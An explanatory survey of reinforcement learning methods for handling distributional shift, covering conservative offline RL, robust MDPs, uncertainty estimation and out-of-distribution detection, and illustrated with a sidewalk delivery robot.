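# Reinforcement learning policies that account for distributional shift while acting

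## What distributional shift means for a policy that is already acting

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions, using a numerical reward to measure success. It produces a policy, which is the rule an agent, such as a robot, uses to choose its actions. Distributional shift is a difference between the data a policy learned from and the situations in which it acts. For example, a robot may encounter a street it never reached in training, or a familiar street covered in snow. Shift harms a policy more than it harms a program that only labels pictures, because each action affects the next situation, and one bad action can lead to a situation where the next action is likely to be worse.

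Most methods that guard against distributional shift set the policy's degree of caution before deployment. Others let the policy respond to shift while it is running. Judging these methods requires knowing what can go wrong and how much of it a policy could detect in time.

### A delivery robot as a decision problem

The standard model for a task such as delivering food by robot along city sidewalks is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write as a tuple $(S, A, T, d_0, r, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states; here, a state is the robot's position and speed and the positions of everything around it. $A$ is the set of actions, such as steering and speed commands. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The reward $r(s,a)$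 might be +10 for a delivery, −100 for a collision and a small penalty for every second of travel. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A real robot has only camera images and a GPS signal, so a fuller model, the partially observable MDP (POMDP), adds a rule that turns states into observations.

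A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over a drive, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$, and the aim of training is the highest expected return. Many algorithms get there through the Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$: the return to expect if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. It obeys a recursion,

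$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right],$$

so the value of an action now rests on the values of the states and actions that come after it. With an accurate Q-function the choice is easy: take the action with the highest value. With an inaccurate one, an error about some distant state works its way back to the decision at hand.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, records the results, updates its policy and repeats. For a delivery robot on a public sidewalk, that is expensive and dangerous. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed dataset, with no interaction during training. Another policy collected the data, and for the robot this would often be a human operator with a remote control.

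*Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of this sort from 3,040 one-minute drives, about 50 hours, by Coco Robotics robots in several US cities. Its system copies the operators and uses no rewards, so it is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, but it depends on the contents of the logs in the same way. Most of the logged driving is uneventful, and the logs rarely show a robot drifting off its path and an operator steering it back.

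### Two sources of shift

The missing recoveries are a coverage gap, meaning the environment is unchanged but the training data omits parts of it. He and colleagues tested their model on ordinary recordings and on recordings altered to look as though the robot had drifted. When the model was trained without examples of recovery, its error in the predicted path two seconds ahead was about 2.6 times as large on the altered recordings as on the ordinary ones. Adding synthetic recoveries to the training data cut that error by nearly a third.

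A policy's own small mistakes can take it into states that its training data does not cover. Levine and colleagues give the standard argument. Suppose a policy learned from correct examples errs with probability $\epsilon$ in states like those in the data, and a drive lasts $H$ steps. At every step there is a chance of about $\epsilon$ that a mistake takes the robot outside the data, where the error rate $\epsilon$ no longer holds and the policy may err at every remaining step, up to $H$ times. Since this can happen at any of the $H$ steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow as $H^2\epsilon$. A procedure called DAgger adds the states that the learned policy itself visits to the training data, with an expert's correct action for each, which lowers the bound to $H\epsilon$. For a drive of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound falls from ten mistakes to 0.1, ignoring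 a constant that both bounds share.

For robots, even the quadratic figure may understate how fast errors grow. It comes from settings with discrete choices, such as chess moves, where an action is either right or wrong. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. The result applies to every algorithm that learns only from an expert's demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning, provided the resulting policy is smooth and depends only on the current state.

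In the proof, the learner faces two candidate pairs of environment and expert, and the demonstrations are not enough to tell which pair is real. No simple policy can both imitate the expert well and keep both candidate environments stable, so small errors compound in one of them. This is a worst case, and the same work shows that ordinary imitation avoids the problem if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's path. The problem arises because the learner doesn't know which environment it is in, which a policy might be able to find out by acting.

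Offline reinforcement learning adds a second source of distributional shift. To outperform the human operators, a policy has to act differently from them, so training must estimate the outcomes of actions they didn't take, such as cutting across the plaza. The Q-function assigns these actions a value whether or not the logs contain anything similar. Picking the action with the highest value then favours actions whose value was overestimated in training, which is why conservative methods penalise or avoid actions the dataset does not support.

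The other source of shift is a changed environment, where the dynamics, rewards, observations or starting states differ from those in training. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026), also about sidewalk delivery, describes a mild case in which the robots in a fleet differ slightly in camera parameters, mechanics and build, so a policy trained on the whole fleet's data may lose precision on any single robot.

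Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also distinguish incomplete data from conditions that changed after the data was collected. The two problems call for different remedies. Incomplete logs are still accurate about the situations they cover, but after a change even plentiful logs may mislead. If the brakes have worn since the data was collected, ten thousand logged stops on one street all overstate how quickly the robot can stop there, and checking whether the logs cover that street would not reveal the problem.

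### What can change, and when

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort such changes by splitting a single step of interaction into its parts. The environment is in a state $s$, the agent receives an observation $o$ and takes an action $a$, and a next state $s'$ and a reward $r$ follow. The joint probability of all five factorises as

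$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s').$$

A different mechanism determines each factor (the first factor's mechanism sets the starting state), and a shift is a change in at least one of these mechanisms. For each mechanism, the table gives an invented example of a change for the delivery robot, beside the taxonomy's own example from a small grid world where an agent looks for a target.

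| Component | Delivery robot | Grid world of Wibowo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | Drives begin at a new depot | The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom |
| Observations | A knock tilts the camera | The agent's field of view shifts by one cell |
| Policy implementation | Engineers compress the network to fit a cheaper chip | Rounding coarsens the scores that decide between actions |
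| Transition dynamics | Ice lengthens the braking distance | Obstacles move one cell per step instead of standing still |
| Rewards | The operating company raises the cost of lateness | Each move costs a thousand times more; the obstacle penalty and target reward shrink to a tenth |

A shift in policy implementation differs from the other kinds because nothing outside the robot has changed. The learned parameters may be the same as before, but a change in hardware or number format slightly alters the action probabilities they produce.

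New observations alone do not count as a shift in this scheme. Pedestrians move about all day, but as long as their habits stay the same, so does the mechanism that produces the next state. Wibowo and colleagues also exclude the coverage gap, in which a policy reaches states missing from its dataset, because it is a consequence of learning and no component has changed. They leave combining this gap with component changes to future work. Levine and colleagues mainly mean the coverage gap when they write of distributional shift. For a policy in operation, the broad sense that includes both is the practical one, because the camera receives a strange image either way and the robot has to act before anyone knows the cause.

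The taxonomy also separates changes by when they occur. A change may happen between training and deployment, which Wibowo and colleagues call the out-of-distribution regime, or during ongoing interaction, which they call the non-stationary regime, and the two can combine. The timing affects how long evidence stays valid. If engineers fitted heavier wheels before the first delivery, what the policy learns about braking in the first hour still holds in the second. But if ice forms at dusk, the afternoon's evidence is out of date by evening, and a policy that still relies on it will brake too late.

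Some changes can be detected only once the policy acts. In an example from the same work, an agent starts 70 per cent of its runs on the left and the rest on the right, and its camera shows the side correctly. Then the proportions swap and, at the same time, the camera starts to produce a mirror image. "Left" still appears in 70 per cent of first images, so counting them would not reveal the fault. Once the agent moves, the image shifts in the wrong direction. Even then, using the data alone to identify which component has changed is, in general, an open problem.

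### Missing knowledge and plain chance

To respond to shift, a policy needs some sign that it has reached the limits of its knowledge. Uncertainty in its predictions is the obvious candidate, but that uncertainty has two sources. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), now the standard introduction, distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and would not be reduced by more data.

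Suppose the robot's software contains an ensemble, meaning several models trained on the same data, and predicts a 50 per cent chance that the wheels will slip. On wet leaves, the logs hold hundreds of crossings and half of them slipped, so every model in the ensemble gives 50 per cent. On a wet metal grating, the logs hold nothing. Half of the models predict a certain slip and the other half a certain grip, and the average is again 50 per cent. A standard formula tells the two apart. Let $Y$ be the outcome and $J$ the unknown fact about the environment, with each model standing for one possibility. Then

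$$H(Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[H(Y \mid J)\right] + I(J;Y),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing $J$ would reveal about $Y$. The total is one bit on both surfaces. On the leaves all of it sits in the first term, which is aleatoric; on the grating all of it sits in the second, which is epistemic.

Only the second term indicates missing knowledge. The risk on the leaves is known, and the policy can already weigh it against taking a detour. On the grating, the policy would learn a great deal from one careful attempt. Spread that doesn't indicate missing knowledge is common in reinforcement learning, and *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lists random rewards, random transitions and the randomness of the policy itself as sources. A robot that slowed down at every uncertain prediction would often be reacting to ordinary chance.

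The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clean than this suggests. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring more features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty; a moisture sensor might make slips on leaves predictable. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, challenges the usual definition by proving that some epistemic uncertainty remains however much more data is collected from the same source. Uncertainty about the grating is of this kind if operators never drive over gratings. Another thousand hours of their logs would not reduce it, though a single crossing would reduce it a lot. Epistemic uncertainty is still the right quantity to estimate, but a measure with that label may not capture it. *Position* (2026) cites three comparisons in which aleatoric measures identified unfamiliar inputs better than epistemic ones, the reverse of what the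 definitions suggest.

Young's result is partly encouraging for a policy in operation, because the robot can often make for itself the observation that no further logs would supply.

### Responding during execution

Classical offline reinforcement learning usually produces a policy that depends only on the current state. A robot that takes the same corner at the same speed responds the same way on its first day and its hundredth. Ni and colleagues argue for policies that depend on the history $h_t = (s_0, a_0, r_1, s_1, \ldots, s_t)$, which is everything the agent has met and done so far. If the last three stops took twice the usual distance, the robot should brake earlier at that corner. The history matters even when the agent can observe the full state, because the agent cannot tell from the state which environment it is in. An adaptive policy is one whose choices depend on what has happened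 since deployment as well as on the current state.

Methods that respond to shift during execution use information gathered while acting to change how the policy acts. Because every policy reacts to what it observes, this information must bear on how far the training can be trusted in the present situation, or on which environment the agent is in. A robot that slows down in fog because the operators in its logs did so is applying what it learned. If it slows down because the camera image resembles nothing in the logs, it is responding to shift, even if it keeps no memory of earlier images. Conservative methods normally determine how to handle shift before deployment, as do robust methods, which optimise for the worst case within a set of possible environments.

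A policy can respond to distributional shift in several ways. It may estimate how unfamiliar the situation is, or keep a belief (a set of weights on the environments that are still possible) and update it as evidence comes in. It may become more or less cautious, plan a route around what it cannot predict, or hand control to a safer policy or a person. It may also adapt to the new conditions, with or without changing its learned parameters.

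## Policies whose caution is fixed before deployment

Some methods fix a policy's caution before the delivery robot leaves the depot. They differ mainly in how they deal with a flaw in Q-learning, the standard way of learning a Q-function.

### Why unseen actions look too good

Q-learning moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. In offline learning, the next state $s'$ comes from the logs, but $a'$ is the action with the highest estimated value, and the logs may contain no example of it.

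Suppose that at some junction, following the sidewalk is worth 6 and appears in the logs many times. Five other actions are worth 4 each and never appear, so the network has to extrapolate their values. Its estimates are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7. The errors average zero, but the policy chooses the action with the highest estimate, 7, and leaves the sidewalk for an action worth 4. The target for the preceding state also uses that maximum, so it is too high by nearly 1.

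Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe how such errors build up. If $\zeta_k$ is the total error after $k$ rounds of training and $\delta_k$ is the error that round $k$ adds, then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right].$$

Training never directly reduces $\delta_k$ for actions outside the data, so each round can pass on old errors, slightly discounted, and add new ones. In one experiment, a simulated running robot trained on expert data had very large Q-values but negative returns, and adding more data of the same sort did not help.

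In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent partly corrects its overestimates by trying the overvalued actions and recording the disappointing results. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) showed how important this correction is in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They trained two agents side by side with the same algorithm and the same data from a simulated hopping robot, but only one agent controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial.

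### Staying with actions the logs support

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a remedy, BCQ, that restricts the choice of actions. A generative model trained on the logged data generates actions similar to those in the data, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the policy takes the one with the highest Q-value. They proved that, in a finite deterministic environment, a version of this rule does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any state in the dataset.

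Kumar, Tucker and colleagues objected that requiring the policy to stay close to the operators' behaviour is too strict. If the operators steered almost at random, the robot would too, even if the logs contained enough information to learn a good policy. Their method, BEAR, aims only to rule out actions the operators hardly ever took, by setting $\pi(a \mid s) = 0$ wherever the operators' probability of $a$ is below a threshold $\epsilon$, and lets the policy choose freely among the rest. A higher threshold reduces errors but may also exclude the best action.

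### Lowering the values: conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, leaves every action available and changes the values instead. Its most common form minimises

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat\pi_\beta}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - y\right)^2\right],$$

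where $y$ is the usual training target and $\hat\pi_\beta$ gives the frequencies of the operators' actions in the logs. The squared term is ordinary Q-learning. The bracket is the CQL regulariser, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The logarithm of the sum behaves like a soft maximum, so minimising it pushes down the highest values in each state, while the term after it pushes up the values of logged actions.

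At the junction above, about 64 per cent of the downward push falls on the unseen action wrongly valued at 7, and nothing in the logs counteracts it. Following the sidewalk receives 23 per cent of the downward push, but the other term pushes that action up by the full amount, so its value rises overall. The squared term then keeps that value near what the logs support.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proved that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's predicted value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value in any state in the dataset. The proof covers Q-functions stored as a table, linear Q-functions and an idealised kind of neural network, but not deep networks in general. In tests on three datasets from the hopping robot, CQL's predictions were 7 to 43 points below the true return. Taking the lowest prediction from 20 Q-functions, a common safeguard, gave values that were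 between about 2,500 and 885,000 points too high. A simpler CQL penalty that only pushes values down gave predictions up to 157 points too low, an example of the excessive caution that Levine and colleagues warn of.

The regulariser applies to unseen actions only in states that the logs contain. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues note that the policy may still meet unseen states after deployment. If the logs contain no snow-covered streets, for example, the network will still produce a value for every action on one, but nothing in training has made those values cautious.

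### Charging for uncertainty

Model-based methods can extend caution to unseen states. They learn a model of the environment from the logs and let the policy practise inside it, which creates a new risk: the policy may come to exploit the model's mistakes. A common defence, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives in general form, is to subtract a penalty from the reward,

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

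where $u$ estimates the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the price.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, showed why this can work. The difference between a policy's return in the model and in reality is a discounted sum of one-step differences, each measuring how far the model misjudges the value of the next state. If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, a one-step difference is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance between the predicted and the true distribution of next states. So if $u$ is never smaller than that distance, setting $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ makes the return in the penalised model a lower bound on the real return. The resulting policy also satisfies

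$$\eta(\hat\pi) \ge \sup_\pi \left\{ \eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\, \epsilon_u(\pi) \right\},$$

where $\eta$ is the real return and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted uncertainty that $\pi$ accumulates in the model. The policy should therefore do about as well as the operators, whose routes the model predicts well, and may do better where leaving those routes costs little certainty. A simulated cheetah, for instance, learned to jump from recordings of running alone.

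In practice the guarantee can't be secured, because nobody has an estimate $u$ that is certain to be large enough. The prescribed $\lambda$ can also be extreme. If a collision reduces the reward by 100 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda$ is 9,900, so an uncertainty of 0.01 would carry almost the same penalty as a collision. Yu and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune.

The original MOPO estimates $u$ as the largest standard deviation that any single model in its ensemble predicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as typically ensemble disagreement, which measures epistemic uncertainty. On the wet leaves of the earlier example, every model predicts a wide spread of outcomes, so the original MOPO's penalty is high. On the metal grating, each model predicts one outcome with almost no spread, so the penalty nearly vanishes even though the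 models predict different outcomes. Real ensembles rarely behave this neatly, and Yu and colleagues found the estimate accurate enough for good performance, but it is poorly suited to penalizing missing knowledge.

This kind of caution can also hold a policy back. In *SAMBO-RL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2024) split the shift in model-based training into model bias, the error in the learned dynamics, and policy shift, the difference between the policy being trained and the behaviour policy that collected the data. They argue that policy shift already pulls the learned policy towards the behaviour policy and slows its improvement. Their method penalises model bias, but on real data it adds a bonus for departing from the behaviour policy.

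MOPO uses its ensemble only during training. The trained policy maps states to actions without it, so an engineer could delete the ensemble before deployment.

### Preparing for the worst environment

Robust methods solve

$$\max_\pi \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} J(\pi, m),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of possible environments and $J(\pi,m)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $m$. For the delivery robot, $\mathcal{M}$ might contain every braking distance from two metres to six. The policy would then brake for six metres everywhere, if long stops are the worst that the set allows.

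*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces this formulation to 2005 work by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, and notes that solving it is NP-hard for general sets, so no efficient method is known. Researchers therefore usually assume a rectangular set, in which the worst case in each state does not depend on the worst case in any other. If the set is also convex, an optimal robust policy can be found in polynomial time, and *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that at least one optimal policy is stationary, meaning it depends only on the current state.

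Worn brakes lengthen every stop, but a rectangular set treats stops at different corners as independent. A long stop at one corner therefore carries no information about the next, and the policy gains nothing from remembering it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, also covers sets without this independence, including "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which limit how many states can depart from their expected behaviour.

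Conservative offline methods are closely related to robust ones. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, proved that the update behind support constraints such as BCQ and BEAR solves a robust problem. The uncertainty set in this problem contains environments that match the logs wherever there is data. Everywhere else, an unseen action leads to a state with no way out, where the worst case is the lowest possible reward at every step. If that reward is −100 and $\gamma = 0.99$, crossing the plaza has a value of −10,000, as though the robot would collide with something at every step from then on.

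The connection between uncertainty penalties and worst-case optimization is approximate. Ni, Derman and colleagues let an imagined adversary pick any environment but penalize it for departing from the true one. The adversary's best choice yields the ordinary expected value minus a term proportional to the variance of the next state's value, plus smaller terms, which they drop. An ensemble's spread then serves as a proxy for that variance. This derivation does not cover CQL, but Kumar, Zhou and colleagues derived a variant of CQL from a related worst-case problem over probability distributions.

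Papers disagree about how pessimistic a policy should be. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent, and favours averaging over the set of possible environments. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) offers evidence for worst-case training. Its method trains a policy against the least favourable model in a set learned from the logs. Returns fell considerably and varied more when a randomly chosen model was used instead, which the paper attributes to the policy overfitting to models that happened to be benign. This result supports pessimism over random sampling for this method, but it doesn't test a policy that could work out which model it was in.

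### Training across many simulated environments

Domain randomisation trains a policy to do well on average across a set of environments, rather than in the worst of them. At the start of each practice run, a simulator draws new values for properties such as mass, friction, sensor noise or lighting. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* that the policy will be able to perform in the real environment if the range of values covers that environment's true properties.

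A policy can score well on average and still do badly on slippery ground if that comes up in only one run out of a hundred. A wider range of training conditions covers more cases, but a policy without memory then needs one behaviour that suits them all. Danesh and colleagues note that there is no clear guidance on choosing the range, and that engineers usually find out whether it was wide enough by trying the policy on the real machine.

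### Limits on expected cost

Offline safe reinforcement learning adds a separate measure of harm. Each step has a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward, and the policy must solve

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le \kappa.$$

For the robot, $c$ could be 1 whenever it passes within half a metre of a pedestrian, and 0 otherwise. A common approach is to train the policy on $r - \nu c$ and raise the multiplier $\nu$ whenever the estimated cost exceeds the limit $\kappa$. The engineer then doesn't have to guess how many seconds of delay a close pass is worth. But the limit applies to an average over drives. If one drive in a hundred has 50 close passes and the rest have none, the policy still meets a limit of 0.5, ignoring discounting.

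The problem with unseen actions returns in offline learning, and it is more dangerous here because a policy that searches for high reward at low cost will tend to find actions whose cost the network has underestimated. A careful method therefore has to assume both low reward and high cost where data is missing. A change in the environment can also cause the policy to exceed its cost limit. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) addresses this by combining constraints with a robust MDP, although its setting is not offline.

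Some variants train a single policy across many values of $\kappa$ and give it the value as an input, so the limit can be chosen at deployment. An operator could set a low limit near a school and a higher one in an empty business park. The policy can then behave more or less cautiously without retraining, as long as the data contains behaviour that fits the chosen limit. The policy does not adjust the limit itself, so if the brakes begin to fail near the business park, the limit stays the same unless the operator changes it.

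### A readiness check before deployment

UARL, the method of Danesh and colleagues, comes closer to responding to shift. It trains an ensemble of Q-functions, or critics, to agree on data from a normal simulation and disagree on data from one with altered properties. Engineers then collect a little data in the real environment using a policy they already trust. If the critics' values for that data vary by more than a threshold, the new policy isn't ready, so UARL widens the range of simulated conditions, trains further and checks again.

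The team tested this on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. They first recorded ten runs with a safe default policy. A new policy trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body failed the check. It passed after they widened the range to 3 kg and trained it for another thousand steps. They widened the range of ground friction in the same way. The robot then completed 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and terrazzo without a failure, carrying a 3 kg load.

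These trials tested a policy that had passed the check, with a load within its training range, so they don't show whether the rejected policy would have failed. In simulation, where a fall does no damage, the team also ran policies without enforcing the check, and returns rose as the critics' disagreement fell. The method needs real data that represents the conditions the policy will face, and it varies only one property at a time.

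UARL thus uses the critics' disagreement to measure unfamiliarity in the real environment, but only to decide whether to deploy the policy. The disagreement does not affect the robot's actions after deployment.

### What each approach guarantees

| Approach | Use of uncertainty | When caution is set | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support constraints (BCQ, BEAR) | Rules out rarely logged actions | Training | BCQ: at least as good as the data-collecting policy | Finite environment without randomness; start in a logged state |
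| CQL | No explicit estimate; lowers values of unseen actions | Training | Predicted value does not exceed true value | Large enough $\alpha$; logged states; simple Q-functions |
| Uncertainty penalty (MOPO) | Reduces reward | Training | Real return is at least the penalised return | $u$ is never smaller than the model's error |
| Robust MDP | Defines the set of environments | Training | Return is at least the worst case in the set | The set contains the true environment |
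| Domain randomisation | Defines the range of simulations | Training | None for any single environment | The range covers real conditions |
| Offline safe reinforcement learning | Can raise cost estimates where data is missing | Training, or an operator's setting at deployment | Average cost stays within the limit | Cost estimates are not too low; environment unchanged |
| UARL | Blocks deployment | Before deployment | No bound on return | The sample represents real conditions |

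Fixing caution before deployment can make a policy easier to test. If the policy depends only on the current state, an engineer can give it any state from the logs or a simulator and see what it will do. A policy that responds to its history has to be tested on histories, which are far more numerous. Offline training also requires no risky trials in the real environment, and the deployed policy does not try unfamiliar actions to learn their effects.

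Uehara and Sun (2021) proved in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* that a pessimistic method can compete with any policy whose behaviour the data covers, even if the data leaves out much of the environment. The proof assumes that the true environment belongs to the class of models the method considers. If operators crossed the plaza safely on a few drives and took the long way round on the rest, the method can learn to cross it, given enough data.

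If the brakes wear, a robust policy keeps its guarantee as long as it was trained on a set of environments that includes worn brakes. CQL's bound no longer holds, because it applies to the environment that produced the logs, and the robot still starts braking at the same distance as before.

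## How a policy can tell that a situation is unfamiliar

A delivery robot with worn brakes will not brake earlier until its software detects that conditions have changed since training. The usual approach is to compute a score at every step that should be low in conditions like those in training and high elsewhere. Some scores need only the current state and the action the policy is about to take, so they can be computed before the policy acts. Others compare what happened with what the training data would predict, so they are available at least one step late.

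Researchers usually rate such a score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Disagreement between models

In an ensemble for this purpose, each of $M$ models predicts the next state from the current state and action. The models start from different random parameters, and each trains on its own random resample of the logs. Where the logs are plentiful they force the models to similar predictions, and elsewhere each model extrapolates in its own way. The score is the variance of the predictions,

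$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\|\hat s^{(m)} - \bar s\right\|^2,$$

where $\hat s^{(m)}$ is the prediction of model $m$ and $\bar s$ is the average prediction.

Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s and brakes, and four models predict its speed one step later. On dry concrete, which is common in the logs, they predict 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.80 m/s, a variance of 0.00005. On a metal grating, which does not appear in the logs, they predict 0.50, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.85 m/s, a variance of about 0.029, nearly 600 times as high.

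*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021), an early comparison of three uncertainty methods, found that ensembles detected unfamiliar situations best and that their performance varied least between environments. Ensemble disagreement can be computed without observing an action's outcome, so a planner can also compute it for actions it is only considering. An ensemble requires training several models and running them all on the robot, which hardly matters when the networks are small. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) timed 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, and ensemble disagreement took about 3 microseconds per step. But training even one extra copy of a large robot policy is a serious expense.

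### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on: the robot passes the same input $x$ through the network $K$ times, with different units off each time, and the score is the variance of the outputs,

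$$u(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|f_k(x) - \bar f(x)\right\|^2.$$

Dropout needs only one trained network, but $K$ passes per decision. The $K$ thinned networks share their parameters, which limits how much they can differ. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, point out that the variants in both dropout and ensembles often end up as similar functions, and that the spread of their predictions can reflect randomness in the data more than a lack of data.

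Detectors based on dropout can miss changes in an environment's physics. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) tested one such detector, UBOOD, on four simulated tasks. It picked out states that the agent had rarely seen in training with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88, but when the team instead changed physical parameters such as gravity, the AUROC was 0.38 to 0.67. The lowest figure, for a four-legged walker, is worse than guessing because the detector tended to score the altered environment as more familiar than the original.

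### Distance from the training data

A more direct method measures how far the current state lies from the logged ones. The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the logged states:

$$u(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu).$$

The covariance matters because two ordinary readings can form a strange pair. The logs may contain plenty of fast driving and plenty of narrow gaps, but no fast driving through narrow gaps. Kernel density estimation (KDE) drops the assumption that the data form one elliptical cloud. It places a small bump $\kappa_h$ of width $h$ on each of the $n$ logged states, and the score is high where the bumps are low on average:

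$$u(x) = -\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa_h(x - x_i)\Big).$$

KDE works less well when the state has many variables, because the data become sparse. In a comparison by Mittag and colleagues, KDE scored 0.82 against 0.75 for the Mahalanobis distance on a moon lander with 8 state variables, but only 0.67 against 0.96 on a humanoid with 45. KDE was also about a thousand times slower.

A rare situation can also be a normal part of the task. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) tested density scores on tasks in which a robot moves quickly to a stable position and stays there. The opening movement makes up little of the data, so it scored as more unusual than the mild disturbances that came later, and some AUROCs fell as low as 0.23.

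### A distance score for policies that see and read

Distance between raw camera images is a poor measure of unfamiliarity, since a passing cloud changes every pixel. Keller and colleagues therefore measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from its input before it produces an action. Their policy, SmolVLA, is a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which produces movements from camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own position readings. It learned from demonstrations, without rewards, but this distance score would apply equally to a network trained by reinforcement learning.

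For an embedding $z$, and the embeddings $Z$ of the training observations, the score is

$$u(z) = k(z,z) - k(z,Z)\left(K_{ZZ} + \lambda I\right)^{-1} k(Z,z), \qquad k(z,z') = e^{-\|z-z'\|^2 / 2\ell^2}.$$

Here $K_{ZZ}$ holds the similarity $k$ of every pair of training embeddings, $\ell$ sets the distance at which similarity fades, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The formula is the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions grow less certain farther from its data. With a single training observation and negligible $\lambda$, it reduces to $1-k^2$, which is 0 at that observation, 0.63 at distance $\ell$ and above 0.999 at $3\ell$. The method needs no retraining, and the team only ran the training observations through the finished policy once and factorised one matrix.

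The alternative score, velocity-field disagreement, is a form of ensemble disagreement. SmolVLA starts from random noise and shifts it in ten steps towards a usable movement, and the velocity field gives the direction of each shift. Computing the score requires training a second policy and measuring how far the two velocity fields differ. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks, both methods ranked tasks by failure rate about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.77 for the better kernel score and 0.75 for velocity-field disagreement. The kernel method took 0.8 minutes on a graphics processor to score 500 starting situations, while velocity-field disagreement took 38.8 minutes.

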